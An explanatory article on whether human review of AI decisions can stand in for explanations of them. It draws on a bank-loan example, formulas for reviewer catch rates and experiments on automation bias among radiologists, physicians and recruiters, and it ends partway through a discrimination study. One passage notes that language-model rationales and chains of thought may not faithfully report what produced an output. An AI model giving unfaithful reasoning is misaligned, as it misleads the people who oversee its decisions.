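# Can human oversight replace explainability in AI decisions? The arguments, the experiments and the expert surveys

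## Human oversight, explainability and the claim that one can replace the other

Human oversight and explainability are two safeguards for decisions that people make with artificial intelligence (AI). Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system or reviews its outputs, and can change or stop them. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable reasons for an AI system's output. Lawmakers and companies often ask for both, but experts disagree about whether an organisation with good oversight needs less explainability, or any at all.

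A loan refusal can illustrate both human oversight and explainability. Suppose a woman asks her bank for £10,000. She earns £30,000 a year, owes money on two credit cards and started a new job four months ago. A model trained on the bank's past loans estimates a 14% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 10%, so the system recommends a refusal. A loan officer looks over the file and confirms the refusal. The officer is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect, and the applicant is the affected person.

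People disagree about whether anyone still needs to know where the 14% came from if a competent officer looked at the file and could have overruled the model. Some argue that the officer's review is protection enough. Others argue that an officer who cannot see the model's reasons has little to check and can only approve what the model proposes.

### Forms of oversight

Companies often promise a "human in the loop", a phrase that can cover quite different jobs. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the use of the phrase as reassurance and finds "insufficient examination of what human oversight actually means".

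In the loan case, the refusal cannot go out until the officer clicks. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls such a person a gate, because the process produces no decision without the human contribution. The bank could instead let the system send refusals on its own while an officer watches and stops any that look wrong. That officer is a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for the gate and use "human on the loop" for the switch. The two jobs may feel much the same to the officer, but if the officer is ill or overloaded, the application waits with a gate, whereas with a switch the refusal goes out anyway.

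A bank can also oversee a model without reviewing each case. Managers set aims and limits beforehand, such as no automatic refusal above £25,000, and auditors check the results later. If an audit in March shows that the model refuses too many people who have just changed jobs, the bank can retrain it for April's applicants. That does not help a woman refused in January unless someone reopens her file. Auditors of large systems also often read only a sample of the files. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that errors in the other files may go unnoticed.

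Organisations can combine these forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a person corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers watch the model's behaviour over many cases and retrain it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes, so that a person decides each case that is above a set value or affects vulnerable people.

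Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off, such as the loan officer's click, as part of making the decision rather than as human oversight. For them, oversight is the separate job of supervising that process from outside, although one person may hold both jobs. This distinction is useful for assigning duties. But the argument about explanations is largely about people like the loan officer, so the wider usage, which includes anyone who reviews outputs and can change them, is more practical for that argument.

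### Why clicking "approve" is not enough

On either usage, a click is poor evidence that anyone checked the decision. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for effective oversight, any of which the loan officer may lack. The officer needs causal power, meaning an override that works and that the bank respects. They need epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation to recognise a wrong refusal and how to correct it. They need self-control, which includes the ability to concentrate, and an officer on the two-hundredth file of the day may have lost it. They also need fitting intentions, so that they are trying to prevent wrong decisions and not just to get through the files.

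Public agencies have failed on several of these at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override the result, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, limited training and local managers who discouraged or even prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review because managers set volume targets.

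An officer with time and authority may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should overrule it. The EDPS concludes that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts it mainly because a machine produced it. Such deference is hard to detect from the outside. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate is consistent with either officers who had stopped thinking or attentive officers using a very accurate tool.

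Telling these apart requires knowing which AI outputs were wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose the loan model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. An officer with a catch rate of 60% corrects 60 and leaves 40. With a false override rate of only 5%, the officer also wrongly changes 45 of the 900 correct ones. The bank ends up with 85 wrong decisions instead of the 100 it would have had without the officer, a small improvement even though the officer caught most of the model's errors.

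### What an explanation can look like

Interpretability, the technical study of how a model's inputs and inner workings produce its outputs, is a narrower idea than explainability. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that explainability concerns why a model recommended a refusal, while interpretability concerns how it reached that recommendation. Usage is not settled, and they note that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. They also treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor's verdict on whether a model is explainable may be "yes, to a certain extent".

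Some models are simple enough to read directly. A decision tree for loans is a series of if-then questions (is income below £32,000? is card debt above £4,000?), and the officer can follow the applicant's path down to "refuse". A large neural network has no such path to follow, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model's output.

Feature scores are a common form. The method known as SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and gives each input a share of the difference:

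prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions of all inputs

The method calculates income's contribution by comparing predictions with and without that input, across combinations of the other inputs, and taking a weighted average of the differences. If the average risk is 6%, the applicant's scores might be +5 points for card debt, +4 for income, +2 for the new job and −3 for a clean repayment record, which brings her predicted risk to 14%. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered versions of her application, runs the model on each and fits a simpler model to the results to show which inputs matter most for applicants similar to her.

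A counterfactual is the smallest change that would have reversed the output. For example, the model would have recommended approval if her income were £38,000. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that this may suit ordinary customers better than technical detail. It gives her a target, but it doesn't show how much weight the model gave to everything else. There is often more than one counterfactual, and paying off £3,000 of card debt might also have reversed the output. The bank could also show similar cases, for instance that seven of the fifty past borrowers most like her failed to repay. For images, the usual equivalent is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a comparable tool for doctors, which highlights suspect regions in a head scan when it looks for bleeding.

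If the bank's system includes a language model, it can also generate reasons in prose. It writes a rationale after the answer, for example that her present repayments leave little room for another loan and that her employment is recent. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes on the way to its answer. Here it might include a sum of her income and repayments, a remark about the new job and a comparison with the bank's limit. Both read far more like an officer's reasoning than a column of scores does, but they are not necessarily faithful, meaning that they may not report what actually produced the output. A rationale could cite her income when the output depended mostly on her postcode. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that reasoning text may not reflect how a model reached its conclusion, and that SHAP and LIME can also misrepresent a model.

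### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The people around this one refusal want to know different things.

| Who | Question about the refusal | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (the loan officer) | Is this output wrong, and should I overrule it? | Feature scores, similar cases |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I change or contest? | A counterfactual, reasons in plain language |
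| Developer | Why does the model make this kind of mistake? | Feature scores over many cases, study of the model's inner workings |
| Regulator | Does the model treat groups of applicants lawfully, and can the bank justify using it? | Documentation, an account of the model's overall behaviour |

Researchers draw up similar lists. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists developers, who use explanations to improve or debug a model; decision-makers, who use them to form appropriate trust in it; and affected people, who use them to contest an outcome or seek a remedy. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists five groups because it separates the users of a system from the organisation that deploys it. Lo, Mishra and colleagues (2023) analysed what loan companies, regulators, applicants and data scientists each need in home-equity lending.

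An explanation that serves one of these people can be useless to another. A local explanation identifies what drove a single output, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. It helps the applicant little to know that card debt is the model's most important input across all customers, and a regulator looking for discrimination learns almost nothing from one woman's counterfactual. Lenders need both kinds of explanation. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) lists among their needs identifying what drives predictions for a specific applicant and for particular groups.

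### Removes, reduces or depends on

People who argue about whether oversight can replace explainability are often arguing about different claims.

The boldest claim is that oversight removes the need for explanations. This is true only if the officer can catch the model's errors well enough without seeing any reasons, and if the officer's review meets everyone else's need for reasons. A counterexample from any one of the four audiences would disprove it.

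A much more modest claim is that oversight and explainability are substitutes, meaning that having one lowers the need for the other. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose something close to this for finance. Taking into account how risky the use is, they would consider letting banks use a complex model that falls only somewhat short of explainability standards, provided it clearly outperforms simpler ones. They list human oversight among the extra measures that regulators may require "to compensate for insufficient explainability". In *AI Explainability*, an article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group republished by Data Privacy Brasil, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute similarly says that strong oversight and domain expertise become critical where explanation is impossible. However, 77% of the article's expert panel, whose members the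 organisers chose rather than sampled at random, rejected the statement that effective oversight reduces the need for explainability.

Others hold that oversight depends on explanations. Linda Leopold of the H&M Group says in the same article that effective oversight "actually relies on" explainability. If so, each makes the other more useful. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) reflects this view. It calls for override powers, limits on workload and decisions that are "interpretable enough for users to evaluate".

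How strongly oversight depends on explainability is an open question. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have knowledge, and they treat explainability as one way to supply it, alongside training, expertise in the field and a good selection of which outputs to review. The loan officer could read the applicant's payslips, work out what she can afford, and know from training that the model does badly with people who have just changed jobs, all without an account of where the 14% came from. Gaube and colleagues write only that explainability "may be" among the prerequisites for effective oversight, and elsewhere they point to its restricted effectiveness.

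Human oversight can depend on explanations and still reduce the need for them. The officer might need a few feature scores to review the file at all, but once officers have shown that they catch errors, a regulator might accept a rougher account of the model's inner workings. Someone can also deny that oversight reduces the need for explanations without believing that it depends on them. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, another member of the panel, rejects the trade-off because, he says, oversight and explainability serve very different purposes.

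David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank told the organisers that one should be specific about "what needs to be explained, to whom, and for what purpose", and in the loan case the answer depends on the person. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations raise the officer's catch rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. A developer can learn from a log of overrides where the model goes wrong, but usually needs more to find out why. The regulator can get part of what it wants from results alone, such as error rates for different groups of applicants. Careful review benefits the applicant by making a wrong refusal less likely. If the refusal stands, though, she will not learn from the review why the bank turned her down or what she could do about it, so someone still has to give her a reason.

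## The argument that tested accuracy and human review are enough

The case for doing without explanations is strongest in medicine, because doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. They use these drugs because patients who take them do better. It seems inconsistent to accept that kind of evidence for a drug but also require an explanation for the decisions of a program that reads scans.

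In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) disagrees with this argument, which he attributes to the philosopher Alex John London (2019). London holds that when people know little about the underlying causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 200 of whom have cancer. An opaque model finds 190 of the cancers, and a model that doctors can read finds 180, with the same number of false alarms. If the hospital picks the readable model, ten more people with cancer go undiagnosed, so it should be able to name a benefit that outweighs those missed diagnoses.

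Explanations have also misled doctors, and a plausible one can do harm if people accept it in place of a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of the disease implied that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

London's approach still requires software to be tested. A hospital would treat a model much as it treats a drug. It would approve the model for a specific task, check it on data from several different places, compare it with existing care in a trial and keep auditing the results.

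### Reliability beyond a test score

A high score on a test set is only part of what makes a model reliable. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the position that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Its example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because the system is reliable, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

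Durán and Jongsma take over four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with real-world data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model.
- **Track record.** They look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
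- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the method and its results make sense.

The last of these can rule out a model that passes every numerical test. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test set, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no reliable sign of criminality.

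Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can do what people want them to do. If a second program produces a heat map to show how the first one reached its diagnosis, the doctor has to trust the second program, whose workings may be just as obscure. They would still add transparency to the list of signs of reliability, and they call it necessary but not sufficient. Their position is therefore more moderate than the claim that a tested system needs no explanation.

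The obvious weakness of this argument is that a model can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A model can also become unreliable over time. For example, a loan model trained while interest rates were low may misjudge applicants after rates rise.

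Auditing would eventually reveal the problem, but perhaps only after two years of missed payments. It may never reveal some of the model's mistakes, because the bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. If the woman who asked for £10,000 would have repaid it, the bank's later data won't show that the refusal was wrong.

An explanation can give earlier warning. If managers know that the model relies heavily on how long people have held their jobs, they can expect trouble when a large local employer closes and thousands of reliable borrowers start new jobs at once. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or to help doctors and machines decide well together. On this view, an explanation supplements testing by suggesting where to test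 next.

### What the reviewer is supposed to add

In this argument, tests establish that the model is right most of the time, and a human reviewer is there to catch the mistakes that even a thoroughly tested model makes.

Durán and Jongsma also want the reviewer to decide whether to act on a result. They argue that a result's reliability justifies a doctor in believing it, but doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both are putting safety first, and improving the algorithm won't settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma therefore want to keep people "in the loop", and they want doctors to be able to explain the treatment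 options to patients, rather than the algorithm.

That part of the reviewer's work needs little insight into the model. The doctor has to understand what a raised risk means and what the treatments do. Catching the model's errors is harder, and it gets harder as the model improves. If all errors are equally costly, review reduces their number only when

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > false override rate × share of outputs that are correct

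If a loan model is right 99% of the time, 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an officer who catches 60% of errors corrects 6 of them. If the same officer also wrongly changes 6 of the 990 correct recommendations, the review adds no accuracy. With the earlier model, which was right only 90% of the time, the same officer could wrongly change up to 59 correct recommendations and still improve accuracy. The argument relies on both tested accuracy and human review, but the more accurate the model is, the less a reviewer can improve on it.

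The reviewer can still help by knowing something the model does not. For example, a loan officer might call the applicant's employer and learn that her new job is permanent. But an officer who has only the same file as the model, and no explanation of how the model used it, has little basis for deciding which ten recommendations in a thousand to change. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people did no better with an accurate but opaque system than without it.

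### Reaching the same goals by other means

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is often a means to some further end, and that treating it as the goal leads people to overlook other ways of reaching that end. She considers three such ends.

One is justification. An officer needs good grounds for relying on the 14% risk estimate, and Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, thinks a reliable process can supply them. She doubts that an account of the model's workings would. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that she compares such an account to the reply of a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be true, but it would give the questioner no reason to think the answer was right.

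Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue, in *All you need is…. justification*, that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest the decision than seeing how the algorithm works internally. They are criticizing only one kind of explanation, however, because someone who has to show why a refusal was correct still has to give reasons for it.

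Another reason to want explainability is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan argues that auditors can compare outcomes without knowing how the model works. They would see, for example, if the bank approved 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 50% from another. Developers also have techniques for reducing such gaps in models that nobody can interpret. The argument is a good one for detecting discrimination, and in one respect comparing outcomes is better than reading explanations one at a time, because a single refusal seldom looks discriminatory.

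But the comparison only covers groups that someone has thought to compare and that the bank has data on. It also doesn't show whether the gap comes from differences in income or from the model's use of postcodes, which the bank needs to know before it can decide what to change. The bank could find out by changing the postcode on a sample of applications and running the model again. This test requires no access to the model's inner workings, but it is also a simple way of explaining the model, so testing and explaining overlap more than the dispute suggests.

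Krishnan argues that interpretability is also unnecessary for the remaining purpose, which is to reconcile the judgements of people and machines when they conflict. The bank could check how often the officer and the model have each been right about applicants who recently changed jobs, and follow whichever has the better record. This works when such disagreements are common enough to tally. It helps much less with unusual cases, where a reviewer is most likely to know something the model does not.

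### Are people any easier to explain?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that people could not meet. They quote a researcher's remark that a well-groomed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. The checker would be unlikely to record appearance as a reason, and may not even be aware of its influence. People often mistake their own motives and invent a sensible reason afterwards.

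Zerilli and colleagues find the same problem among judges, who have far more training in giving reasons. They cite a review of research which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, however hard they try to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to support it. Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords wrote that it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such rules would keep better tools out of the fields that have most to gain from them. They propose that the standard of transparency depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

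Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but oppose the demand for a model's "innards". They would have the bank give the applicant the kind of reasons a person might give, such as which factors counted most and what would have changed the result. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Their argument is against one demanding form of explainability, and it does not support replacing reasons with a human reviewer.

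Some philosophers defend the double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is less dangerous. Human minds developed slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so their failings are familiar. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. A bank knows that its officers may favour well-dressed applicants and can train them to guard against it, but it doesn't know a new model's failings as well. Hill's point is a good reason to be more cautious with machines, but it does not by itself show that explanations are the best precaution, since unfamiliar failures are also a reason for more testing.

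One apparent advantage of people is that others can question them. A manager can ask the loan officer why she refused an application and whether she would have approved it if the applicant had been in her job for two years. The officer's answer to the second question is only a guess about her own behaviour, whereas the manager can change "four months" to "two years" in the model's input and see what it does. But the officer may mention something that was never in the file, such as a worrying phone call, and when a similar case arrives, the manager can hold her to the reasons she gave. Changing a model's inputs shows how it uses the information it has, but not what that information leaves out.

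### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of missing information. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. Another system learned written rules from the same records, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

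The pattern in the records was real. Caruana (2017) explains in slides for a talk that doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without the treatment that was keeping them alive. Caruana thought the neural network had "probably" learned the same pattern, and the researchers judged the network too risky to use on patients.

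Ordinary testing would not have found the fault. Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training, and those records came from the same hospitals, where doctors had given asthmatic patients the same extra care. If, for example, 5% of asthmatic patients died under that care, compared with 10% of the others, a model that predicted 5% for asthmatic patients would have looked accurate. It would have scored better than a model that rated them as high-risk, as the hospital needed.

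A trial in which the model decided on admissions would have been a better test, but it might not have revealed the problem either. Suppose that 8% of patients have asthma, and that the model sends them home, raising their death rate from 5% to 20%. If better decisions about everyone else cut the death rate in that group from 10% to 8.5%, the overall death rate would fall from 9.6% to 9.4%. The trial would count as a success although deaths among asthmatic patients had quadrupled. The researchers would have seen the harm only if they had reported results for asthmatic patients separately, and by then patients would have died.

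Case-by-case review might have done better, since doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A doctor who noticed "asthma" in the notes beside a low score could well have admitted the patient anyway. But the score might have been low because the patient was young and had good blood pressure, and a doctor who saw only the number could not have told that asthma had lowered it. A busy doctor might also have deferred to a model with an excellent test record. Even careful review could catch only mistakes that doctors would recognise, and Caruana asks in his slides what other "bad patterns" the network had picked up that the rule-based system missed.

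On London's view, the model in this case correctly predicted how likely a patient was to die given the usual care, which was all its data could show. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care. The remedy, on this view, is to establish what the data can support and approve the model only for that purpose. If the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

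This diagnosis of the error is correct, but people first have to notice that they are asking the wrong question. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) helps identify when that is likely to be a problem. It accepts that systems for sorting post or avoiding aircraft collisions can work without explanations, but argues that explanations are needed when people have not fully specified what they want from a system. Here, "predict who will die" was an incomplete version of "find out who needs a hospital bed", and the researchers discovered the difference by reading a rule.

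The episode most directly supports the view that developers and medical experts should study what a model has learned before a hospital uses it. The researchers found the fault before any patient was at risk, and they found it in a readable model trained on the same data, without any explanation of the neural network itself. The episode therefore does not show that every doctor needs an explanation with every score.

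### Does explainability cost accuracy?

London's argument is strongest when a hospital has to give up accuracy to get a model it can understand. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people must often make this choice, because neural networks and models that combine many decision trees were usually more accurate than single decision trees and other simple models, but harder to read. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a "myth" that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The two statements are compatible, because a trade-off can be common without being unavoidable.

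Caruana's own work went on to narrow the gap. His team developed a kind of generalised additive model, which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each input:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The model learns each f from the data, and people can plot it on a chart. The f for age can rise slowly until 65 and then steeply, which a simple weighted sum cannot do. A doctor can see that asthma lowers the score and have the developers correct it. In the summary of a talk, Caruana says the method often matches the accuracy of far more complex models.

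Four broader comparisons cited by Buijsman, published between 2020 and 2022, also found no clear tendency for accuracy to fall as explainability rises. The accuracy gap could still be large on a particular task. Additive models, for example, suit a loan file, where each column has a meaning that an officer can check, but they are much less suited to a head scan, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

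To find out whether it faces London's dilemma, a bank or hospital can therefore build the best readable model it can and compare it with the opaque one. If the readable loan model makes 102 mistakes in every 1,000 cases and the opaque one makes 100, the bank gives up very little accuracy by choosing the one its officers can check. A hospital whose readable model misses ten more cancers than the opaque one has a much harder choice.

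## How well people catch AI errors without explanations

Whichever model a bank or hospital chooses, whether review improves accuracy depends on three numbers. Let a be the probability that the AI is right, f the false override rate and c the catch rate. Then

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The formula assumes that overriding a correct output always produces a wrong decision, as it does when the only options are to approve or refuse a loan.

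Without review, accuracy is simply a, so review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs and catches 30% of its errors. Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, which is worse than no review. The reviewer would have to catch more than 45% of the errors to help. The required catch rate rises quickly as the AI improves:

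| Accuracy of the AI | Catch rate needed if f = 5% | Catch rate needed if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | impossible | 99% |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly overrides more than about 1% of its correct outputs will add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every error the AI makes.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. Human review that removes 6 errors and adds 50 could still be worthwhile if the 6 are missed cancers and the 50 are unnecessary second scans.

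Whether oversight counts as successful also depends on what the bank or hospital compares the result with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose two possible standards. Either the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. If doctors are right 80% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, oversight meets only the second standard.

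### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

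The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so by the formula the inexperienced group's overall accuracy was about 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%, worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. The very experienced group reached about 71%, roughly the same as accepting every suggestion. Missed errors caused most of the wrong decisions, but both groups also rejected close to a fifth of the correct suggestions.

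A tool that was wrong 30% of the time would be unlikely to reach a clinic, and people might check a more accurate one less carefully. The comparison is also between images with correct suggestions and images with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have graded correctly without any suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, allows that comparison because its nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Expertise therefore protected readers in both studies,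 though only partly in the mammography one.

Training people about AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

### An AI that slowly fails

Reviewers may also have to notice that a system they have learned to trust is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third and none of the last.

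In the first block, the AI made one mistake in ten recordings, while the participants were right only 81% of the time. They must have overridden between a tenth and a fifth of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the mistake. In the middle blocks they did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they caught 58% of the errors. Random guessing would have caught 50%.

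The researchers expected participants to resist bad advice better if they first had to commit to their own answer. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. This did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the people who decided first did worse than the others (52% compared with 65%).

The participants who decided before seeing the AI's advice gave initial answers that were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so poor hearing cannot explain the result. Yet they became less confident in those answers as the AI deteriorated. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants had come to doubt themselves more than the machine. Only one in eight mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had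 noticed.

This was a laboratory task with no patients, and the AI failed much faster and more completely than most real systems would. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, so it is unclear how much the bad advice alone affected the result. However, the mismatch was meant as an extra warning sign, and a slower decline could be even harder to notice. If a model's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, a doctor who sees 100 outputs a month will see about three errors instead of one, and can easily attribute the increase to chance. Schlicker and colleagues therefore think that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, are better placed to find such failures.

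A case in Sánchez's review supports them. Routine clinical use of a sepsis model had not revealed its poor performance. When researchers tested the model independently, it scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When people reject good advice

Rejecting too much advice can do as much harm as accepting too much. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had also tested their mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that they knew to be correct about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time.

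The paper is known for finding that recruiters did worse with the 85% AI than with the 75% one. Recruiters working alone spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds more, and those with the better AI spent no longer. Accuracy differed much less. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 74.4% with the better AI and 75.4% with the weaker one. A gap of one percentage point could easily be chance, and the weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a score that also factored in the recruiters' confidence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a good AI reduces effort than that it reduces accuracy.

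Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. The recruiters with the better AI were right 74% of the time but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so they were intervening too much. They must have rejected at least an eighth of its correct recommendations. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases followed it only 85% of the time. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. The instructions described the better one as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and it is hard to know whether the recruiters responded to this wording or to the accuracy figures.

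Doctors have underused good advice too. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes such results partly to doctors trusting their first impressions over accurate recommendations, and warns that long experience may worsen this tendency. This complicates the finding that experience protected radiologists from bad advice. Experts who overrule the AI more readily will catch more of its errors but may also reject more of its correct outputs.

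The pattern extends beyond these experiments. *Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to lower accuracy where the AI was better and raise it where the people were better, roughly as the formula predicts.

Even so, trials show that AI can help doctors do better than they would alone. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. In a trial of colonoscopy, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40% to 55%. Neither trial compared these results with the AI working by itself, so they don't show that the doctors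 corrected the AI's mistakes.

### Discriminatory advice

Reviewers also ought to resist recommendations that are accurate but discriminatory. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants.

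Some participants decided alone, some used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

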